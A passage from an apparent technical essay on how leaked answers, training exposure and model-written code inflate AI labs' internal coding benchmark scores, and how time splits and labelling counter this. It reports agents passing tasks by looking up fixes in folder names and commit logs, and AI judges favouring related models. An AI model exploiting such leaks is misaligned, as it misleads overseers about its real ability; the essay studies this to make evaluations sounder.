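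How much commit history an evaluator should remove depends on what the test is meant to measure. Jain deleted all of it and started a fresh repository with a single commit, which suits a test of skill in unfamiliar code. But engineers often consult old commits, so an evaluator forecasting performance on next month's work should keep them and remove only the commits made after the task began. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of debugging in distributed systems, took this approach. In early runs, agents had found the bug report's number in the name of their working folder and searched the log for it. After *DistDebug-Bench* removed the later commits and renamed the folders, the share of GPT-5.4's attempts flagged for leakage fell from 28.3% to 1.1%.

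Exposure in training needs a separate check. The debugging study included one, which questioned GPT-5.4 about 66 of the bugs with no repository, tools, history or internet. The study also tested whether older bugs, which have had more time to reach training data, were easier for the agents. It found almost no relationship, with correlations between about −0.11 and 0.06 across 13 set-ups. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Java and Go tasks, also treats lookups and training exposure separately. It deleted git metadata to stop lookups, and it dropped repositories that models seemed to have trained on, judging by how well the models could continue text from them.

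Run-time leakage can turn into exposure if a lab records its agents' work and trains on the successful attempts. An attempt that succeeded because the agent looked up the fix would then put the fix into the next model's training data. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a safeguard in which its developers audit recorded attempts for signs that the reference solution reached the agent, and use the verdicts when selecting attempts for training.

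### Whether a single sighting leaves a trace

The argument that an exposed score overstates ability has five premises:

1. The training data contained the reference change, or material that reveals it.
2. The model retained something useful from that material.
3. The evaluation prompt is close enough to the material for the model to use what it retained.
4. This turns some failures into passes.
5. The work that the score is supposed to predict will not come with answers the model has already seen.

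If all five premises hold, the model will do worse on new work than its score suggests. The last premise is true almost by definition for next month's tasks, and the first depends on what is in the lab's data. Jain's results show that the fourth can fail for many tasks, because a capable model would have passed them anyway.

The main objection, a reasonable one, is that the model may not retain anything useful from the data-loader fix. If the fix is 500 tokens long and the training data contains 10 trillion, the fix makes up one part in 20 billion. The model adjusts to it once, slightly, and then adjusts to all the data that follows.

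The best support for the objection is *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data with benchmark questions inserted between 4 and 144 times. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter (a number that training adjusts). After 15 times that amount, a model with 124 million parameters showed no measurable benefit from questions it had seen 12 times. In another run, they inserted all the copies early, and training on five Chinchilla amounts of fresh data eliminated the effect of even 144 copies.

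OLMo-7B, a larger open model, showed a similar pattern. Four copies of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. Many recent models train for well over five times the Chinchilla amount, so a single early exposure to the data-loader fix may well have no lasting effect.

The same experiments also show when the objection fails. With the amount of training data fixed, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 points for one about 13 times as large. For models trained on just the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues estimated that even one copy could add up to 3 points. Forgetting also depended on new material. When later training kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the copies stopped fading. Memorization was strongest when the copies were spread evenly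 through training.

Later studies broadly agree. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same fading, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on text with known insertions. With 100 billion tokens of training data, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. The effect was weaker with 500 billion tokens, and the larger model memorised text after fewer copies than the smaller one.

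In the Hubble experiments, models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. This is a problem for evaluations on internal code, because internal data may well come late in training, as it did in Gemini for Google, and leave the model little time to forget it.

In most of these experiments, the model only had to pick the right answer from a few options. Writing out a fix from memory is harder. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models on 0 to 3,162 copies of a test of competition mathematics problems and had them write full solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but scores jumped sharply at around 100. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and the models were less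 likely to reproduce long solutions than short ones.

These results cast doubt on both the premise about the prompt and the one about retention. The evaluator writes a new description of the data-loader bug, which may not resemble anything in training, and the model has to recover a fix that runs over several lines. However, Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had only 344 million parameters, and a debugging task may require the model to remember only one sentence. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on several paraphrases of invented biographies could answer new questions about the people in them, but models trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals. A diagnosis that appears in a ticket, a review and a chat is arguably more like the biographies than the exam questions.

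Post-training complicates the objection further, since it may bring back a memory that seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four open models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Both groups then went through ordinary post-training with no test items. Afterward the contaminated models scored higher again, by more than 2 points in nearly every comparison and by up to 4.

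Some of that advantage reflected real improvement. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, the contaminated models did better only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning they also did somewhat better on similar tests they had not seen, so they had learned something general from the leaked questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning could instead make heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the solutions they had memorised. They had contaminated their models from the start of training, which may explain part of the difference.

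Failing to detect exposure is also weak evidence that the model has forgotten what it saw. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on test questions and then applied reinforcement learning. The model's test scores rose, while the accuracy of a statistical method for identifying the leaked questions fell from high to near chance.

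At least some full-size models retain test answers. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, keep writing after it had answered a question from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It wrote the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. The researchers got it to reproduce 96% of HumanEval this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. But HumanEval has been public since 2021 and the web is full of copies, so this is weak evidence about text that appears only once in a model's training data.

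The objection is probably right about a fix that appears once, early in pretraining. It is much less convincing when the fix also appears in later snapshots, a commit, a code review and several session logs, and some of these are used in post-training. None of the controlled experiments used a frontier-size model or a company's internal code, so they don't show how many times a model must see a fix before the objection no longer holds.

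### How much exposure adds to a score

If the premises hold, simple arithmetic gives the size of the error. Let *c* be the share of test tasks whose answers the model has seen, *p* its pass rate on the tasks it has not seen, and *q* its pass rate on the ones it has. Then:

score = (1 − c)p + cq

If half of 100 tasks are exposed, *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.70, the model passes 20 of the 50 unexposed tasks and 35 of the 50 exposed ones, for a score of 0.55. On new work of the same difficulty, it would pass 40%. The inflation is the score minus *p*, which simplifies to *c*(*q* − *p*), or 15 points here.

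The formula assumes that the exposed tasks are otherwise no easier than the rest. They may be older and simpler, in which case the model would have passed more of them anyway and the formula overstates the inflation.

A lab cannot determine *p* from the score alone. A model that had seen a quarter of the answers, and passed all of those tasks and 40% of the rest, would also score 0.55 (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 1.00). To find *p*, the lab has to know which tasks are exposed or test the model on tasks whose answers it cannot have seen.

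Because *q* cannot exceed 1, the formula also implies that the inflation is at most *c*(1 − *p*). If half the tasks are exposed, a model that would pass 90% of new tasks can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one that would pass 40% can gain up to 30. Tests that models mostly fail therefore have the most room for inflation, and labs tend to choose such tests for tracking dangerous abilities.

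The researchers who tested ERNIE made a rough correction of this kind by rescoring four models with every leaked item marked wrong, which amounts to setting *q* to zero. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6. This overcorrects, because ERNIE would surely have solved some of the leaked items without help. If the researchers found all the leaks, its uninflated average lies between the two figures, but their strict matching rule may have missed some.

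The value of *p* depends on what the lab wants to measure. Suppose the same model would pass only 30% of comparable tasks in another company's repository. Its score of 0.55 then overstates its skill in unfamiliar code by 25 percentage points, 10 from codebase familiarity and 15 from exposure. As a forecast of the lab's next month of work, the score is too high by only the 15 points from exposure.

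### Effects on safety decisions

Suppose the lab has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do half of its engineers' tasks. The model in the example scores 0.55 and crosses the threshold, although it could do only 40% of new tasks. This mistake is fairly safe because the lab takes precautions sooner than it needed to. But if staff find out that exposure caused the alarm, they may dismiss the next high score for the same reason, even though that score may reflect real ability.

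An inflated score is more directly harmful when the lab treats high ability as reassuring. For instance, a lab might rely on a model to find bugs in the software that monitors other models. If the model's debugging score came partly from memory, the lab will trust it with more of that work than it should.

Differences in exposure can also create a false trend in scores. Suppose two successive models would each pass 40% of new tasks and 70% of tasks whose answers they saw in training. If the older model has seen 10% of the answers, it scores 43%. If the newer one has seen half of them, it scores 55%, and the lab appears to have gained 12 points. If the lab then removes the answers from its training data and builds a model that passes 50% of new tasks, that model scores 50% and appears worse than the previous one, even though it is better.

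Published results contain both a false ranking and an exaggerated trend. Before the correction for leaked items, ERNIE had the highest average of the four models that the researchers compared, and afterwards it had the lowest. Jain's figures for run-time leakage show what can happen between generations of one company's model. At their maximum effort settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differ sharply on SWE-bench Multilingual only when they can look up answers:

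| Test conditions | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git history and web available | 76.3% | 91.2% | 14.8 points |
| History removed, web mostly blocked | 76.1% | 82.0% | 6.0 points |

More than half of the apparent progress disappears under the stricter conditions. Some of the lost points may reflect honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so 6 points could slightly underestimate the real progress. Either way, extending the first trend to predict when a later model would reach a threshold would give too early a date.

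A lab can also make the opposite error and underestimate how much its models help its own research. It may keep internal code out of the model it sells and test that model, but give its staff a version trained further on the company's repositories. Using the numbers above, the tested model would pass 30% of tasks from the lab's code, while the staff version would pass 40% of the engineers' new work. If the threshold were 35%, the lab would report that it was below the threshold even though its engineers were already using a model above it.

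In Google's trial of its customised model, developers needed fewer rounds of back-and-forth, which suggests that this kind of gap can be real. Underestimating the model is the more dangerous error, because the lab would put off safeguards it already needs. To avoid this, the lab has to test the version its engineers use, on tasks whose answers that version cannot have seen.

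## When earlier models wrote part of the code

In the data-loader example so far, an engineer found the bug and wrote the fix. At a leading lab in 2026, the engineer would more likely describe the odd training curve to a coding model and let it write most of the fix. The reference change would then be model-authored code, meaning an earlier AI model wrote some or all of it. If the lab later tests that model's successor on the task, the successor may have an advantage even if the lab never trained it on the repository.

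### How much of the labs' code AI writes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put the share at three-quarters or more. Anthropic published its figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI's comes from a conference talk by its president, Greg Brockman, which The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reported. Google's comes from a statement by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The companies count different things:

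| Company | AI-written share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% (May 2026) | Lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | 90% or more | Estimate by the company's leaders, including scripts and experimental code |
| OpenAI | Roughly 80% (2026) | Brockman's spoken estimate, with no stated method |
| Google | 75% (April 2026) | New code that AI generated and engineers then approved |

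Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative. Its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include automatically generated files, so people typed less than 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier made a looser claim of 90%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this held for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was more like 50%.

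The reported share of AI-written code can depend as much on the definition as on the date. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI completed 50% of code characters at Google. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives Google's share as 25% in October of that year, though AI use there surely didn't halve in four months.

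Statements by individual engineers are even less useful. Fortune (2026) quotes one who shipped 22 pull requests in a day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, and an OpenAI researcher who no longer writes any code. Neither gave a company-wide figure.

An evaluator would want to know the share of merged changes that AI wrote, since each test item comes from one change. The share of lines can be very different. If a model writes one change of 9,100 lines and people write nine changes of 100 lines each, AI has written 91% of the lines but only 10% of the changes. Pull requests are a more suitable unit than lines. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March. But those figures cover GitHub as a whole, not the labs' internal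 code.

### From one model's session to the next model's test

Suppose a lab keeps the data loader's repository out of training. In March an engineer fixes the bug with the lab's current model, and in September the lab tests a newer model on the task. The answer can still reach the newer model at several points:

1. **The debugging session.** The older model finds the faulty multiplication and writes the running count, and the lab trains the newer model on the session log.
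2. **The correction.** The engineer pastes the reviewer's comment about old checkpoints into the session. If the lab trains the newer model to prefer the corrected edit to the first one, the newer model learns to handle them.
3. **A later question.** In April another engineer asks the older model why checkpoints contain a field called `documents_seen`. The model reads the repaired file and explains the old bug. This log reveals the answer even though nobody in the session was fixing anything.
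4. **Synthetic data.** The lab trains the older model further on its engineers' sessions, then uses the updated version to write coding exercises for the newer one. One exercise asks for a loader that can restart after a change in batch size, and the updated model bases it on the fix.
5. **An earlier run of the test.** The lab gives the finished test item to the older model to get a score for comparison. If it adds the successful attempts to its training data, the newer model trains on the exact prompt along with a working solution.

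Writing the fix in March does not by itself change the older model, which keeps no memory of the session unless the lab saves one or trains the model on the log. The synthetic-data route therefore needs that extra round of training. Without that training, the older model might still write a similar exercise, but only because it could already solve such problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose that they train new models partly on older models' output. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also used specialised internal and outside models for purposes that may include coding. Anthropic reports that some of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 came from its own models that are not on the market. Neither disclosure shows that the data included reference changes. OpenAI had run all three GPT-5 generations on its internal debugging test, but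 its summary does not list evaluation attempts as a source of training data.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses the term "indirect contamination" for this route, in which the model that writes the synthetic data may have memorised test material and reproduced some of it. The researchers compared gains from training on three sets of physics problems, two that drew on public sources and one that was private. The gains were 5.6, 5.9 and 5.7 percentage points, so the possibly exposed problems gave no visible advantage. A lab could make the same comparison if it had some tasks that neither the older model nor the newer one could have seen.

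### Experiments with teachers and students

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote, or it may learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities carry much more information because they also show how likely the teacher was to choose each of the other tokens.

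*Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) showed how test answers can pass from a teacher model to a student model. The researchers trained teachers on the questions of GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test, and then trained students to match the teachers' outputs on a separate set of medical questions. A two-layer student reached 74% on GPQA, compared with 26%, about chance, when trained on the medical questions without such a teacher. A student with 3 billion parameters reached only 39%. The researchers point out that a developer could do this by accident, by using a teacher without knowing what it was trained on.

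Students can also pick up something from the teacher's text alone. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students on teachers' answers to everyday instructions unrelated to GPQA. A student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 31.3% on GPQA when its teacher had trained on the benchmark, and 26.3% when it had not. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the gap shrank to 1.5 points. The researchers used GPQA's hardest subset, which has 198 questions, so the first gap amounts to ten questions and the second to three, which could easily be chance.

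The number sequences come from research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then often names cats when asked for its favourite animal. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written reasoning.

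This matters for internal evaluations because a lab could search all the older model's output for the data-loader fix, find nothing, and still pass something on to the new model. It is much less clear whether a particular fix would be passed on. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested skills instead of preferences in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and trained a student model on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to as much as 60%, while a student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 27%.

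But the student could already count letters a little. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the output of a small random neural network, a task no model could have seen before. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content. It learned part of the task only when the researchers trained it on the teacher's probabilities.

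A bug fix could resemble either case. If the newer model can almost solve the data-loader task already, training on unrelated output from a teacher that knows the fix might help it a little. If the fix depends on an arbitrary fact about the lab's systems, the random-network result suggests that the newer model would have to see that fact in the text or train on the teacher's probabilities.

Subliminal learning is also much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few percent for the Llama student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer even between models with different architectures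 and training data. But only 14% of those students picked up more of the teacher's preference than every control student, compared with 97% when teacher and student were the same small model.

It therefore matters whether a model was built from an earlier one. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, so its link to GPT-5.6 may be closer to the weak case. Grok 4.6 is Grok 4.5 with further training, which is closer to the strong case.

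Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of the small add-on that most of these studies train. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million. None of these experiments tested whether a student could write a bug fix that its teacher had been given. For now, a session log that contains the fix in plain text is a far more likely source of exposure than a hidden signal in unrelated output.

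### Similar code without exposure

A newer model might also write nearly the same fix as its predecessor without having trained on that fix. The two models probably trained on much of the same public code, and the lab may have trained them to write in the same style. If the older model used the name `documents_seen`, the newer one may well use it too.

A close match is therefore weaker evidence of exposure when the reference change is model-authored. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the newer model saw the fix, and that a model that had seen it would closely match it 80% of the time. If a person wrote the fix, an unexposed model might match it only 2% of the time. After observing a match, the lab should put the chance of exposure at:

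(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82

If the predecessor wrote the fix, an unexposed successor might match it 30% of the time. Replacing 0.02 with 0.30 lowers the probability of exposure to 0.23, so exposure remains fairly unlikely even after a match that would make it likely for a human-written fix.

The lab can estimate the 30% with the original version of the older model, which it trained before the fix existed. It could give that model the task 20 times in fresh sessions and count the close matches. The newer model might match more or less often, so this is a rough baseline, but it is better than assuming that unexposed models rarely match.

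Research on AI judges shows that models trained on another model's output come to resemble it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and trained a separate student model on each set. A simple classifier could tell which student had written a response 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

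AI judges also tended to favour students of related models, a bias that Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They measured it as the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates under that judge and an unrelated one. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, about what a student would get if it won 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge. The score was 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the teacher and 2.8% when it was more distantly related. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, though, it was about zero.

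Familiar style does not affect the results of hidden tests, so this finding does not carry over directly to code that the lab grades by running it. It would matter if the lab used an AI judge to compare a patch with the reference change, or to decide whether an explanation of a bug was good enough. Li and colleagues found that programming questions were among the more affected types. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether coding sessions with Claude succeeded, and on the most open-ended tasks the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. The judge may be accurate, but checking its verdicts against human ones would make that rise more convincing.

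Hidden tests can introduce a similar bias when a model writes them. If the older model wrote a test for its own fix, the test might look for `documents_seen` in the checkpoint instead of checking which batch comes next. A successor model that tends to choose the same names would pass, but a human engineer who saved the same count under another name would fail.

### Tasks that earlier models could already do

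As models write more of a lab's code, the history of merged changes contains more of the work that models are good at. An evaluator who picks tasks from that history at random will get an easier test each year.

Suppose a new model passes 90% of the tasks its predecessor could do and 30% of the others. If the predecessor could do 20% of the tasks in an old test set, the new model scores 42% on it (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). If the predecessor could do 80% of the tasks in a recent set, the new model scores 78%. The 36-point difference comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

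The 78% is still a good forecast if next month's work has the same mix as the recent set. But a rise from 42% to 78% doesn't measure progress between two models if one was tested on the old set and the other on the recent set.

Models also add work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors. An evaluator sampling from that month's merged changes could draw dozens of these fixes. Many are probably similar, so training on a few might reveal part of the solution to the others.

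Labs can counter this bias by choosing difficult tasks, as OpenAI did for its debugging test. But if a lab does this by discarding every task the current model can solve, the test will understate the share of ordinary work that models can do.

### Comparisons with human time

Evaluators often describe a task by how long it takes a person. The research group METR, for example, estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When the engineer fixed the data loader alone, the recorded time of two days was a usable measure. If the engineer and the older model fix it together in three hours, and the engineer pays attention for 40 minutes of that, neither number shows how long a person would need unaided.

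The lab can ask the engineer to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, which the company estimates would normally take two to three days. In another, the engineer overseeing the 800 API fixes thought a person would have needed four years. These estimates can't be checked because nobody did either job without AI.

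Engineers' estimates of how long a task would take without AI may well be too high. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If engineers overestimate unaided time twofold, a one-day task goes into the test set as a two-day task, and a model that solves such tasks appears able to handle work twice as long as it can.

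The more reliable method is to have an engineer who has not seen the fix do the task without AI. At a day per bug, 41 bugs would take one person about two months of work. Suitable engineers may also become harder to find. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months, and someone that out of practice may be slower than engineers were in 2024.

### Labels, linked logs and separate scores

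The easiest remedy is to label each commit with the model that helped write it. Coding tools can add these labels automatically, but teams often squash a pull request when merging it, which combines its commits into one and can remove the labels. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, notes that squashing strips Claude Code's labels, so its count of 514,000 labeled pull requests a week is a minimum. Its *OpenAI Codex* profile also warns that counts based on labels the agents add themselves can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements. A lab can track its own code more reliably, although Anthropic's attribution system has gaps too.

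Even an accurate label can be too coarse. In the data-loader case, the older model found the faulty multiplication and wrote all the code, while a human reviewer realised that old checkpoints would break. If labels were based on who wrote each line, the fix would be labelled model-authored. That is right for a debugging item about the cause of the lost data but wrong for the hidden test on old checkpoints, because the reviewer worked out the hard part.

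Linking session logs to merged changes would preserve this detail. The lab could store the session's identifier with the pull request, then use the log to see who contributed what. If an evaluator turned the fix into a test item, the lab could find that log and keep it out of training. The link would not lead to April's session about `documents_seen`, or to a session the engineer abandoned. Some sessions may also take place in another company's tool. According to The Decoder, some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, and Google may not have complete logs of those sessions.

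With labels or logs, a lab could report separate scores for human-written and model-authored tasks. The main difficulty is that most changes are likely to mix human and model code. If only 10 of 100 tasks are purely human-written, each one moves that group's score by 10 points. The human-written group may also get harder over time, because engineers increasingly write by hand only what models cannot do. A newer model could then improve overall while scoring lower on human-written tasks.

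A gap between the two scores could mean that the model inherited answers or that the model-authored tasks are easier. Running an unrelated model on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the newer model passes 85% of model-authored tasks and 50% of human-written ones, while an open-weight model from another developer, running on the lab's own machines, passes 60% and 40%. The outside model's 20-point gap suggests how much easier the model-authored tasks are. The remaining 15 points of the newer model's gap could come from inherited answers or from its resemblance to the model that wrote the fixes, and the lab would have to look for exposure directly to tell which.

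## Choosing tasks by date

A lab can avoid much of the work of searching for leaked material by using a time split, which means testing each model only on problems that its engineers solved after the model's training data ended. If the newest training material dates from July and nobody understood the data-loader bug until August, the model cannot have learned the fix in training, so the lab doesn't have to search the repository, session logs or older models' outputs for it.

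### How a time split works

The lab needs one date for the model and one for each task:

1. List every stage of the model's training, from pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning, and note the date of the newest material in each. The latest of these dates is the model's last data cutoff.
2. Date each candidate task by the first appearance of its solution.
3. Keep only the tasks whose solutions appeared after the cutoff.
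4. Repeat the process for every new model, because its cutoff will be later.

Choosing a cutoff takes care because the date a developer advertises may cover only part of the training. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026. A task from January 2026 would look safe by the pretraining date but could be in the post-training data. GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap. OpenAI says its web crawling for the model ended around May 2026, but that some of the data was collected as late as 6 August.

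Reinforcement learning can make a model's cutoff date even later. If the model could browse the web or a live repository during this training, the cutoff for that stage is the day the training ended.

A lab can look up its own models' training cutoffs, but outsiders often can't. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. SWE-rebench (2026), a public leaderboard that tests coding agents on recent GitHub issues, uses release dates instead. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. This rule is cautious, since a model can't have trained on anything newer than its release, but it wastes the tasks from between the cutoff and the release.

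### Why the merge date is too late

The obvious date for a task is the day engineers merged the reference change. But by then the solution may have existed for weeks. Suppose a model's last data cutoff is 30 June, and the data-loader fix has this history:

| Date | Event | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | In a session with a coding model, an engineer works out that the loader multiplies all past steps by the current batch size | The cause of the bug |
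| 9 June | The engineer writes a running count on a draft branch | Most of the fix |
| 23 June | The engineer merges the count, and a colleague reverts it because old checkpoints no longer load | The need to handle old checkpoints |
| 14 July | The engineer merges a version that handles both cases | The full reference change |

The relevant date is when the solution first appeared anywhere the lab collects training data. The task is safe by two weeks if judged by its merge date, but the training data could still include the diagnosis, most of the code and a strong hint about the hidden test on old checkpoints. If the lab never trains on session logs or draft branches, it can ignore the first two events, but the reverted change is still in the main commit history. A design document from April that proposed a running count would make the date earlier still.

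A task's date can depend on what the model has to do. This task dates from 2 June if it is a debugging item, where the model only has to explain the lost data. The pull-request version is partly new, because nobody had written the code for old checkpoints before July.

Finding the first appearance can take a lot of work. Searching for `documents_seen` would find the draft branch but not the conversation a week earlier. A simpler rule is to use the date someone first reported the problem, since people rarely write down a solution before they know about the problem. Some public benchmarks select tasks by issue date for this reason. The rule can fail inside a lab, where an engineer may discuss a bug with a coding model before opening a ticket.

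Strict dating also favours short tasks. If the gap between the cutoff and the test is four weeks, a project that took six weeks from its first design document to the final merge cannot qualify. Long projects would be the best test of whether a model can do research, so a time split probably overstates how well the model can handle them.

A new repository can contain old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023 and used in RepoBench, a test of code completion. About 15% showed strong signs of memorisation in the three models tested, although the repositories were created after the models' reported cutoffs. One of these repositories collected several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. The same problem could arise in a lab if an engineer started a new module by copying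 an old one, including its bug fixes.

### A window of a few weeks

Recent models are released very soon after their last training data. OpenAI's data for GPT-6 Astra ends no later than 6 August 2026, and the model came out on 3 September, four weeks after that date. Anthropic reports that some of the data for Claude Opus 5 ran into July 2026, and it released the model on 23 July, about three weeks later at most. The lab also needs time to build the tasks and run the model before it decides on a release. More tasks become available afterwards, but too late to inform that decision.

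Suppose the engineers merge 200 changes in the window and one in ten makes a usable task. That leaves 20 tasks. If the model passes ten of them, its score is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

The model's true pass rate on this kind of work could therefore be from about 28% to 72%. If the lab has promised extra safeguards at 40%, it can't tell from this test whether the model has reached that threshold. To reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points, the lab would need about 96 tasks, or 960 merged changes. Running the model several times on each of the 20 tasks would give a steadier score on those tasks, but it wouldn't make the tasks more representative.

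The one-in-ten figure is roughly in line with public benchmarks. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a test of code review, kept 350 of about 3,000 pull requests, or 12%. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) got 21,336 coding tasks from about 450,000 pull requests, less than 5%. At the *SWE-rebench* rate, 200 changes would leave nine tasks and a margin of error of 33 points. A lab should do better, because *SWE-rebench* lost many tasks when unfamiliar software failed to install automatically, and a lab already has its own code running.

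A large lab may also merge far more than 200 changes in four weeks. The limit is then the work of writing prompts and checking tests. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of an existing benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that AI audits had flagged in 200 tasks. Hard research bugs are scarcer than ordinary changes, and a lab might struggle to find another 41 like those in OpenAI's debugging test in a month.

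Public benchmarks have the same shortage. The *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) had 57 tasks for February 2026 and 860 in total as of June. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, only three questions were newer than GPT-5.4's cutoff.

### Frequent releases and changing task sets

Each new model needs new tasks, because its training data may include the ones that were fresh for the last model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives release dates of 9 July for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 September for GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks apart. A bug that OpenAI's engineers solved in mid-July would have been new to Sol, but it could have been in Astra's training data by 6 August. If a lab updated its model every week with its engineers' latest sessions, the window for fresh tasks would shrink to a few days. At the rates in the example above, even a full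 week would supply only five tasks.

Constantly changing the tasks also makes models hard to compare. If two models each pass half of their own 20 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 31 points. The tasks may also vary in difficulty from one window to the next. On SWE-rebench's tasks for January 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%. On February's tasks, they scored 57.4% and 58.5%. The organisers had also changed the rules, for instance by dropping a limit of 80 steps per task, so we can't tell from the scores how much easier the February tasks were. Comparing K2 Thinking's January score with K2.5's February score would suggest an improvement of almost 15 points, even though the two models were about equal on the February tasks.

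A lab can compare an older model fairly with a newer one by running the older model again on the newer model's tasks. Tasks that appeared after the newer model's cutoff will normally be new to the older one as well. This works for a pair of models, but it doesn't put every model the lab has built on a single scale. It also requires keeping old models running. Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-rebench on the October 2025 tasks but has no score on the February ones. A lab has less excuse for such gaps because it can keep copies of its own models.

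### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

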